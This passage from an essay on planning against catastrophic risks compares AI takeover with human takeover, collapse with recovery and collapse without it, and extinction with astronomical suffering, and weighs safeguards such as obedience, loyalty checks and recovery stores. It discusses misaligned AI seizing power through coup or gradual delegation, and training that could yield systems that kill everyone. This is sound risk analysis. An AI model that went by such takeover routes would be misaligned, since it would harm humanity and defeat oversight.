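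In each row, the better measure is the same whether extinction follows a quarter of takeovers or nine tenths. This supports Greenblatt's view that this probability rarely matters. The better measure differs between rows because someone who thinks life without power would be fairly good has much more reason to pay for shelters. Greenblatt also notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if they do not prevent a takeover in the long run.

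Putting human rule and AI rule together under "disempowerment" hides a distinction that planners need, because the best ways to prevent them are very different. Making AI systems reliably obedient reduces the risk of AI rule but can help a would-be dictator. Checks for secret loyalties, or rules that stop a chief executive from using a company's models unsupervised, do more to prevent human rule. The survey respondents also wanted more work on human takeovers and slightly less on takeovers by misaligned AI.

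Knowing who rules is useful mainly as a clue to how they gained power. For choosing safeguards, it is more useful to know whether they gained it through a coup or gradual delegation than who they are.

**Collapse with or without recovery.** The same war could lead to either result, depending on what the survivors have left. Seed stores, printed manuals and machines that work without a network may not prevent the war, but they could determine whether its effects are permanent. The RAND report, as The Sociable quotes it, adds that a much smaller population would be less resilient to the next natural catastrophe, so the survivors might need protection for a long time.

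If survivors would recover from a collapse in 90% of cases, raising that chance to 95% would halve the risk of permanent collapse. Halving the chance of collapse would do the same and would also save many lives. Preparing for recovery is therefore the better choice only if it is considerably cheaper or easier than prevention. But a planner who didn't distinguish permanent from temporary collapse might not consider preparing for recovery at all.

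Distinguishing suffering from extinction can reverse a choice between two ways of building the same AI system. Suppose one training method has a 10% chance of producing a system that kills everyone and leaves nothing that can feel. Another has an 8% chance of the same result and a 1% chance of producing a system that creates suffering on an astronomical scale. A developer who compared only the total chance of catastrophe would choose the second method, because 9% is less than 10%. If extinction has a badness of 1 and the suffering has a badness of s, the expected losses are 0.10 for the first method and 0.08 + 0.01s for the second. The first method is therefore better if the suffering is more than twice as bad as extinction. Both methods fail through misalignment, so a developer who sorted the failures only by cause would miss this difference.
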